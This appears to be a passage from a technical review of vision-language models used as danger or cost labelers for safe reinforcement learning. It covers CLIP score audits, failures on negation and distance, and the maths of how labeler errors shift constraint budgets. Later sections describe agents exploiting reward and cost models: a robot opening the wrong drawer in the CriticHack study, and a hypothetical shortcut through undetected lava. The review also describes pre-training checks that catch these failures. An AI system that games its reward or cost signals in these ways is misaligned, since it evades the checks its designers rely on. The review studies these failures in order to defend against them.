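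| CLIP ViT-B/32 | two labels | −0.18 | +0.39* | −0.69* |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | original eight | +0.14 | +0.84* | −0.71* |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | original eight | −0.59* | +0.29* | −0.52* |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | two labels | −0.41* | +0.23 | −0.35* |

The danger score also rose when the same small model was given better-separated captions, and when it was replaced with the larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. Qwen2-VL-7B, which answers a yes-or-no question about each caption, showed a smaller and less reliable rise. When Tetteh and Fleming redrew the comparison moments 200 times, the rise was clear in every draw for ViT-L/14 with the original captions, but in only 72% of draws for Qwen2-VL.

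The ViT-L/14 result is the audit's best evidence that a frozen model may recognize danger, and it deserves as much attention as the negative results. But a score can rise before a crash either because the model recognizes the barrier or because the picture has begun to look like a generic accident scene. The tests with distant hazards and negated captions would distinguish between these explanations, but they used only ViT-B/32.

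### Replacing the score with a constant

If the gate gave no warning on MetaDrive Hard, the reduction in catastrophes there still needs an explanation. Tetteh and Fleming trained new policies with the gate fixed at 0.850, its average over 600 episodes driven without CLIP. In another version, they replayed gate values from a different episode, which vary as smoothly and widely as real ones but are unrelated to the current image.

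| Gate for the reward bonus | Training runs | Catastrophe rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CLIP bonus | 10 | 0.281 | 0.353 |
| Real gate | 10 | 0.192 | 0.239 |
| Constant | 15 | 0.176 | 0.217 |
| Gate from another episode | 15 | 0.210 | 0.263 |

The constant did at least as well as the real gate. This control is more informative than the random rule embeddings in SMALL, which probably removed most of the cost signal along with its meaning. A constant keeps the size of the signal and removes only its connection to the scene. It would also be easy to run on most of the systems in the previous section, because anyone who can train a policy with a score can train another with that score's average.

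The experiment shows that the benefit can arise without a gate that responds to the picture, but it doesn't show that the real gate is useless. The difference between the constant and no bonus is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but it is smaller than 0.133, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect. Significant results from experiments of this size often exaggerate the effect. The constant and the real gate differ by 0.016 (p = 0.71), which doesn't prove they are equally good, because the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either one. The replayed gate did not differ clearly from any of the others.

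The constant replaced only the gate. If the new policies kept the safe score that the gate multiplies, the bonus still contained some visual information, but too little to make it vary much from step to step.

It is unclear why a nearly constant bonus would make driving safer. The bonus may discourage maneuvers that end the episode early by giving the car a small reward for every step it stays in the episode. It may also encourage inactive driving, as it may have done in the earlier runs on Hard. Tetteh and Fleming did not test either explanation.

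They also worked out when a danger score adds nothing to a cost, even if it looks informative. Suppose the learner adds b times a score u to the cost, and for every possible policy the average score is a straight-line function of the average cost, αC + β. Then a budget of d on the combined cost is the same as a budget on the original cost alone, as long as 1 + bα is positive:

$$C \le \frac{d - b\beta}{1 + b\alpha}$$

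If d is 25, b and β are 1 and α is 0.2, the new limit is 24/1.2 = 20. The designer could have set the same constraint without a vision-language model by lowering the budget from 25 to 20. Nobody has checked whether any real score meets this condition.

The audit covers three models, none large by 2026 standards, and uses only simulator images. Photographs of real streets may look more like CLIP's training images than rendered racetracks do. The training experiment used one driving simulator and one algorithm. The best-supported claim is therefore about the ViT-B/32 prompt margin on the racing task, where several different tests agree.

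### Rules that say "not"

Vision-language models also mishandle negated captions in settings far removed from racetracks. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In one task, a model chooses the correct caption for a picture from four options, such as "This image includes A but not B." The original CLIP scored at most 39%, compared with 25% for guessing.

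On one set of photographs, CLIP picked the right caption 82% of the time when that caption stated what was in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was absent. The second result is worse than guessing because CLIP gives higher scores to captions that mention something visible. For a photograph of a dog, the false caption "This image does not include a dog" can score higher than the true caption "This image does not include a cat". Models up to seven times larger were no better.

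This affects safety captions too. One of VLM-Safe-RL's four safe captions describes a car driving "without collisions", and CLIP may treat it much like a caption about collisions. Captions that directly describe the forbidden event avoid most of the problem.

The weakness seems to come from CLIP's training on online captions, which seldom mention what a picture lacks, rather than from embeddings in general. A text-only sentence encoder that Alhamoud and colleagues examined separated "X" from "not X" cleanly, which is somewhat reassuring about labelers that compare a rule with a written description. Fine-tuning CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negations raised its accuracy from 39% to only 54%.

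Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, found that CLIP's text encoder represents negation. A simple classifier applied to the encoder's middle layers could tell captions from their negated versions at least 99% of the time. That result alone doesn't show that the encoder links the word "not" to the right object, but when they shifted the encoder's activations in the direction of negation, the share of image searches whose top result met both parts of the query rose from 45% to 54%. They needed only 4,000 captions to find this direction and did no fine-tuning. They also point out that earlier search benchmarks count many correct images as wrong, so some published scores understate CLIP's ability.

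Generative models do better, but their answers still depend on how the question is worded. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 600 AI-generated pictures that people had also judged. If the prompt specified a bench that is not wooden, the question can be "Is the bench wooden?" or "Is the bench non-wooden?", and the two answers should be opposites. The table gives accuracy on negated requirements for each wording, and how often the answer changed when the wording did.

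| Model | Positive question | Negated question | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.4% | 59.7% | 40.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 76.7% | 59.9% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.4% | 72.1% | 77.5% |

With the positive question, Qwen3-VL-32B matched the human judges, who agreed with each other 80.0% of the time. This suggests an easy improvement for a cost labeler. For the rule "stay off the carpet", the question should be whether the robot is on the carpet, with "yes" counted as a violation. Asking whether the robot is obeying the rule adds a negation that the model may miss.

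*NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models on negated questions and found that accuracy first fell and then rose as model size increased. On the same benchmark, *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) measured accuracies of 65% to 73% for three models with about 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose to between 76% and 79% when each model first wrote a one-sentence strategy for questions of the same form.

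Their other test is closer to how people write rules. It expresses negation without the words "not", "no" or "without", much as "lava is off limits" does. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o was right 57% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 50%. The strategy prompts raised GPT-4o to 64% and Qwen3-VL-8B to 68%.

More recent commercial models still make such mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly. On questions about pictures, the models repeated their original answer, now wrong, in 26% to 43% of cases. They did so more often when the original answer was confident, judging by the open models in the study. However, the questions are odd, in the style of "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model might take the "not" for a mistake. A check on a safety rule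 would normally be a yes-or-no question, so these rates probably overstate the problem for cost labelers.

### Rules that say "too close to"

Distance rules were already POLCO's weak point, and they are also difficult for pretrained models. The most direct test is *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which uses 355 pairs of pictures of a worker and an excavator. In each pair, the worker is inside the machine's operating zone in one picture and outside it in the other.

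Qwen2.5-VL labeled 84.5% of the near pictures hazardous, but it labeled only 25.9% of the far ones safe. It labeled both pictures correctly in only 47 pairs. InternVL3.5 labeled all 710 pictures hazardous. If used to label costs, it would penalize a worker anywhere in the picture.

Driving models can have the opposite bias. Before fine-tuning, the CR1 model in *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026) correctly identified no collisions in driving videos and mostly answered "Normal Driving". After fine-tuning, 94.7% of the collisions it reported were real, but it still missed 45% of all real collisions. In both cases, the models seem to answer according to what usually happens in that kind of scene, so they tend to report danger when an excavator is beside a worker and normal driving when a video shows a road.

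A low false-alarm rate can also be misleading. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that one robotics model raised fewer alarms but still missed contacts with the surroundings. Other models correctly identified that a person was nearby but did not relate this to the robot's body or motion.

Vision-language models can misjudge distance in a single picture partly because they treat objects higher in the image as farther away, which is usually correct on flat ground. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, separated questions where the farther object is higher from questions where it is lower. Qwen3-VL-235B, a very large open model, scored 73.3% on the first kind and 41.7% on the second in one benchmark. A robot using this model might judge a cable hanging close to its camera to be far away, because the cable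 would be high in the picture.

The same model did much better on another benchmark (98.1% and 90.8%), so the shortcut doesn't dominate everywhere. Training on more spatial examples had mixed effects. With two million, the gap fell to 3.4 points for one small model on one benchmark but widened to 36.9 points for a different small model on the other.

*Lost in Space?* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for simple relations, with most of the tested models scoring above 90% on basic spatial relations within one image. The models did worse when they had to compare two images. GPT-5 scored 0.66 at working out how a camera had moved around an object, compared with 0.91 for people and up to 0.99 for a conventional image-matching program. When the two images were swapped, GPT-5 correctly reversed its answer only 59.7% of the time. A strong model may therefore be able to apply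 a rule about contact, but a rule against approaching something too quickly is harder because it depends on movement between frames.

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "near" itself, since people in Elfatairy and colleagues' study agreed with each other less about proximity than about color. Their evaluation method uses separate programs to find the objects and trace their outlines, then counts two objects as near if the gap between them is less than 0.75 times their average radius. On whole pictures, its results agreed with human judges better than those of seven of the eight models. Because it applies a fixed rule instead of asking a model, rewording a requirement can't change its answer. But it measures the gap within the picture, so checking a rule to stay one meter away would still require a depth sensor or another way to measure real distance.

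## How do labeling errors change what the agent learns?

The Lagrange multiplier responds to whatever cost it receives. If a model predicts that cost, training limits the number of predicted violations, which may differ a lot from the number of real ones. The gap depends on the model's errors and on how often the agent encounters the situations that cause them.

### What a budget of ten allows

Suppose an episode has T steps and the agent breaks the rule on a share p of them. The labeler detects a share r of these violations (the detection rate, or recall) and wrongly reports a violation on a share f of the harmless steps (the false-alarm rate). The average predicted cost is

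$$\hat C = T\big[\,r p + f(1-p)\,\big] = T\big[\,f + (r-f)\,p\,\big]$$

With a budget H, and r greater than f, the agent appears to comply as long as

$$p \le \frac{H/T - f}{r - f}$$

In the gridworld of Lou and colleagues, episodes last up to 300 steps, and the fine-tuned labeler had a precision of 89.8% and a recall of 98.0%. The value of f also depends on how common violations were. If 10% of steps broke the rule, 1,000 steps would contain 100 violations, and the labeler would report 98 of them. A precision of 89.8% implies about 11 false alarms among the 900 harmless steps, so f would be 0.0124.

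An agent that never breaks the rule would still have an average predicted cost of 300 × 0.0124, or about 3.7. It can therefore meet a budget of 3 only by also avoiding harmless situations that the labeler mistakes for violations, such as standing next to lava. Until it does, the multiplier keeps rising. With a budget of 10, false alarms use up part of the budget, so the agent can commit only about 6.5 real violations. The last two rows of this table change one error rate at a time.

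| Labeler | r | f | Predicted cost of a perfectly safe agent | Real violations allowed by a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Example | 0.98 | 0.0124 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Half of violations missed | 0.50 | 0.0124 | 3.7 | 12.9 |
| Twice as many false alarms | 0.98 | 0.0248 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

Small changes in f matter this much because nearly all steps are harmless. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of the test steps broke the rule. With the same precision and recall, a budget of 10 would allow about 8.5 real violations if that share were 5%, and only 1.7 if it were 20%, so a designer can't choose a budget from precision and recall alone. A designer who knew r and f could correct for them. In the example, a budget of 13.4 predicted violations would allow 10 real ones.

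### Errors that stay the same

As long as r and f are fixed, the average predicted cost is a straight-line function of the true cost. This makes the labeler a special case of the proposition in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, under which adding such a signal to the cost has the same effect as changing the budget. The added signal here is the labeler's error, the predicted cost minus the true cost. Its average is Tf + (r − f − 1)C, where C is the true cost per episode, and putting this into the proposition gives

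$$C \le \frac{H - Tf}{r - f}$$

which is the earlier limit multiplied by T. The proposition concerns only which policies meet the budget, not how easily training finds a good one.

Tetteh and Fleming point out that even a perfect violation detector would lose its timing information if its output entered training only through the averaged multiplier update, as the danger score does in VLM-Safe-RL. Lou and colleagues' labeler avoids this because the policy update also uses its predicted cost at each step.

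The difference r − f also appears in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes language models trained on an unreliable grader's right-or-wrong verdicts. In the paper's mathematical model, if the grader accepts good answers more often than bad ones, the bad answers eventually disappear, and noise only slows this down. If it accepts bad answers more often, they take over. In experiments with a small model writing Python code, the researchers deliberately corrupted the verdicts and saw the same switch from improvement to decline.

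That reassuring result doesn't fully apply to budgets. The training method in that analysis compares answers with one another, so false alarms that raise every score equally cancel out. A budget is an absolute limit, and every false alarm counts toward it, so even a labeler far better than chance can make a budget of 3 nearly impossible to meet.

A learned cost function can rank every episode correctly and still get the size of the costs wrong. Suppose nine episodes each have a true cost of 10 and one has a cost of 200. The average is 29, above a budget of 25. If the learned function assigns the bad episode a cost of 60 instead of 200, the ranking stays the same but the average drops to 15, so the agent appears to stay within budget.

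Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that systems often underestimate costs when they learn them from people's comparisons of episodes. One accident often leads to others, so a few episodes have very high costs, and the standard preference model tends to estimate these too low. They therefore train the model to predict costs well above the safety threshold for unsafe episodes. This raises the estimates but doesn't necessarily make them accurate. ShieldVLA's safety margin could have the same problem, because Tayal and Nambi fit it to labels that record whether an episode was unsafe, not how unsafe it was.

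### Better labels, fewer violations

Lou and colleagues also measured how label quality affected the trained policy, using the map that is full of lava except for one winding path. When GPT-3.5 condensed each rule, their agent averaged 3.2 violations per episode. Without the condensing step, the labels were much less accurate and the agent averaged 6.8 violations, with similar reward.

Both averages probably understate the violations in episodes where the agent could break its rule. This map has no water or grass, so an agent told to avoid either can't break its rule. If the three terrains were forbidden equally often and the averages cover all episodes, the agent stepped on lava about 10 times per episode with condensing and 20 times without it when lava was forbidden.

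The false-alarm rate from the scattered layout doesn't necessarily apply to this map either, because a safe agent here walks beside lava much of the time. If the labeler raised a false alarm on one path tile in ten, an agent that spent 300 steps on the path would have a predicted cost of 30 without touching lava.

On the same map, Lou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the rule and the description of the scene, and asked whether the agent had broken the rule. The policy trained on GPT-3.5's answers earned the lowest reward and committed the most violations of all the versions. GPT-4 missed far fewer violations. The policy trained on its answers was safer and gradually learned to earn high rewards, but it was still worse than the policy trained with the similarity-based labeler.

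These are 2024 results with models that are now obsolete, and a current model would very likely judge such short descriptions much better. Judging images is still harder. Tayal and Nambi found free-form VLM judgments too noisy and inconsistent for stable training. *RoboReward* (2026) describes similar errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics. The model gave a robot 2 out of 5 for successfully opening a drawer, and full marks when a robot was still holding a toy above the towel where it belonged.

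### When wrong labels make the agent safer

In some of Lou and colleagues' tasks, the agent trained with predicted costs was safer than agents trained with true costs. This may be partly because the predicted costs made the budget stricter. Lou and colleagues kept the default settings of PPO-Lagrangian and changed only the source of the cost. If both agents had a budget of 10, the labeler in the example would have limited its agent to 6.5 real violations. The natural control is an agent trained with the true cost and a budget of 6.5. If that agent were just as safe, the location of the false alarms would not matter.

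The effect of a false alarm probably depends on where it occurs. On an empty floor it only hinders the agent, but beside lava the agent learns to keep its distance, so a random wrong move is less likely to end in a violation. TTCT's early costs may have helped in a similar way.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* deliberately uses cautious cost functions that flag some safe examples as violations. The system checks each function against recorded data, where it must catch every one of up to 100 known violations and the share of safe examples it flags must fall within a chosen range. If the function fails either check, the language model receives the results and tries again.

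The researchers added this method to three existing algorithms that learn from recorded data, using recordings with all violations removed. Averaged over 17 simulated robot tasks, cost fell by 79% to 94%, but normalized reward also fell by 50% to 72%. The method also includes a learned simulator of the environment, so the cautious cost function doesn't account for all of the drop in cost. Still, safety got worse when they removed either the instruction to be cautious or the checks on the function.

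Too many false alarms can stop an agent from doing its task. SMALL's ants lost more than half their reward without the yes-or-no flag. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) shows the same problem in a robot that plans its path using estimates of its distance from danger. The robot reached the goal safely when it had exact distances or a network trained on the whole workspace, but when random noise was added to the distances or the network was trained on only half the workspace, it stopped short because it treated safe areas as dangerous.

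### The agent changes the error rates

The calculations so far assumed that r and f stay the same, but training changes where the agent goes. Suppose a labeler detects all lava except lava in deep shadow, which accounts for 2% of the violations in the test data, so its detection rate is 98%. During training, the agent discovers a shortcut that crosses 20 tiles of shadowed lava. The labeler misses all of these violations, and the predicted cost is only the false alarms on the other 280 steps, about 3.5 in total. This is below the budget of 10, so the multiplier falls and the agent keeps using the shortcut. It commits 20 violations per episode, although the fixed error rates implied a limit of 6.5.

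The agent can also learn to avoid harmless tiles that trigger false alarms. f then drops toward zero, and the same budget allows about 10 real violations instead of 6.5. Training tends to make the predicted cost too low because it rewards the agent both for avoiding false alarms and for finding violations that go undetected. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since the agent only has to come across such behavior by chance and earn more reward from it.

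Random labeling mistakes are less dangerous than consistent ones because the agent can't rely on them. When Low and colleagues corrupted some of the labels used to train their cost model, the agents' true cost stayed near or below the limit with up to 10% of labels wrong, and rose modestly in some tasks with 20% wrong. A model that consistently mislabels shadowed lava could do more harm with a much lower error rate.

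### Opening the wrong drawer

The clearest experiments on such exploitation involve learned rewards rather than costs. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a pretrained model that estimates the probability of success from video frames and an instruction. The upper drawer was already partly open, and pulling it further counted as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer stayed shut. Before training, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

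| Source of the reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's true completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would think that training had gone well, and the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem either. Robometer's area under the curve was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.539, barely above chance, for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure mostly reflected the other failures, most of which were easy to recognize because the robot had achieved very little.

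Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that maximizes reward while penalizing changes to the original policy. In the ideal case, the new probability of an outcome is proportional to

$$p_{\text{old}} \cdot e^{\,\text{score}/\beta}$$

where a smaller β means stronger optimization. Before training, successes had an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The overall average was 0.32, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. As a rough check, suppose every attempt gets the average score for its type and β is 0.5. The formula then predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures. The measured rates after training were 27% and 25%.

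A bad outcome can become more common even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace. This rule can be used to predict exploitation before training. Luo and colleagues applied it to a task in which the robot had to stack a particular cube, and predicted exploitation in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%, while in the other two it fell from 18% to zero. Across nine training studies, the rule was right every time, and they made seven of the predictions in advance.

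The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Before training, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts. This rose to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the true completion signal.

In a more extreme case, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026, *From Demonstrations to Rewards*) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a VLM's judgments of success as the reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The VLM often labeled attempts successful too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

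### From rewards to costs

These experiments didn't involve budgets, but the same pressure applies to a cost labeler, because the agent has more incentive to commit a violation that earns reward if the labeler misses it. If a robot can save time by brushing past a vase, the labeler's accuracy on that contact matters much more than its accuracy on thousands of frames of empty floor.

The drawer results also suggest how a language constraint could fail. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores apparently reflected whether a drawer was opened, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. A cost labeler with this weakness might detect that a robot had touched something but penalize contact with an object the constraint didn't name.

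Luo and colleagues recommend a check before training. The developer runs the initial policy, sorts the outcomes by hand or with the simulator, and compares the average score for each type of outcome. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. An equivalent check for a cost labeler would measure its detection rate separately for each kind of violation, especially violations that help the agent complete the task.

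If the check finds a problem, training more gently only delays it. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object the instruction did not name back to its starting position, re-rendered the frames and scored the new ones, so the robot got no credit for opening the wrong drawer. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true signal. This method would be harmful for many constraints, because putting a knocked-over vase back would erase the evidence of the violation.

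Gumbsch and colleagues kept the VLM and rewrote its prompt before training, using a few correctly labeled demonstrations. A second VLM proposed new wordings, and the system kept those that reduced errors, weighting false reports of success 100 times as heavily as missed successes. Policies trained with the new prompts did better than those trained with other VLM rewards. For a cost labeler, the weights should probably favor catching violations, since a missed violation is usually worse than a false alarm. But tuning the prompt for this requires examples of violations, which careful experts' demonstrations rarely contain.

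Checking the model's labels on the initial policy's episodes can't reveal errors in situations that policy never reaches, such as the shadowed lava before the agent discovers the shortcut. The developer would have to repeat the check on new episodes as the policy changes, and each time someone would have to label a sample without relying on the model being tested.
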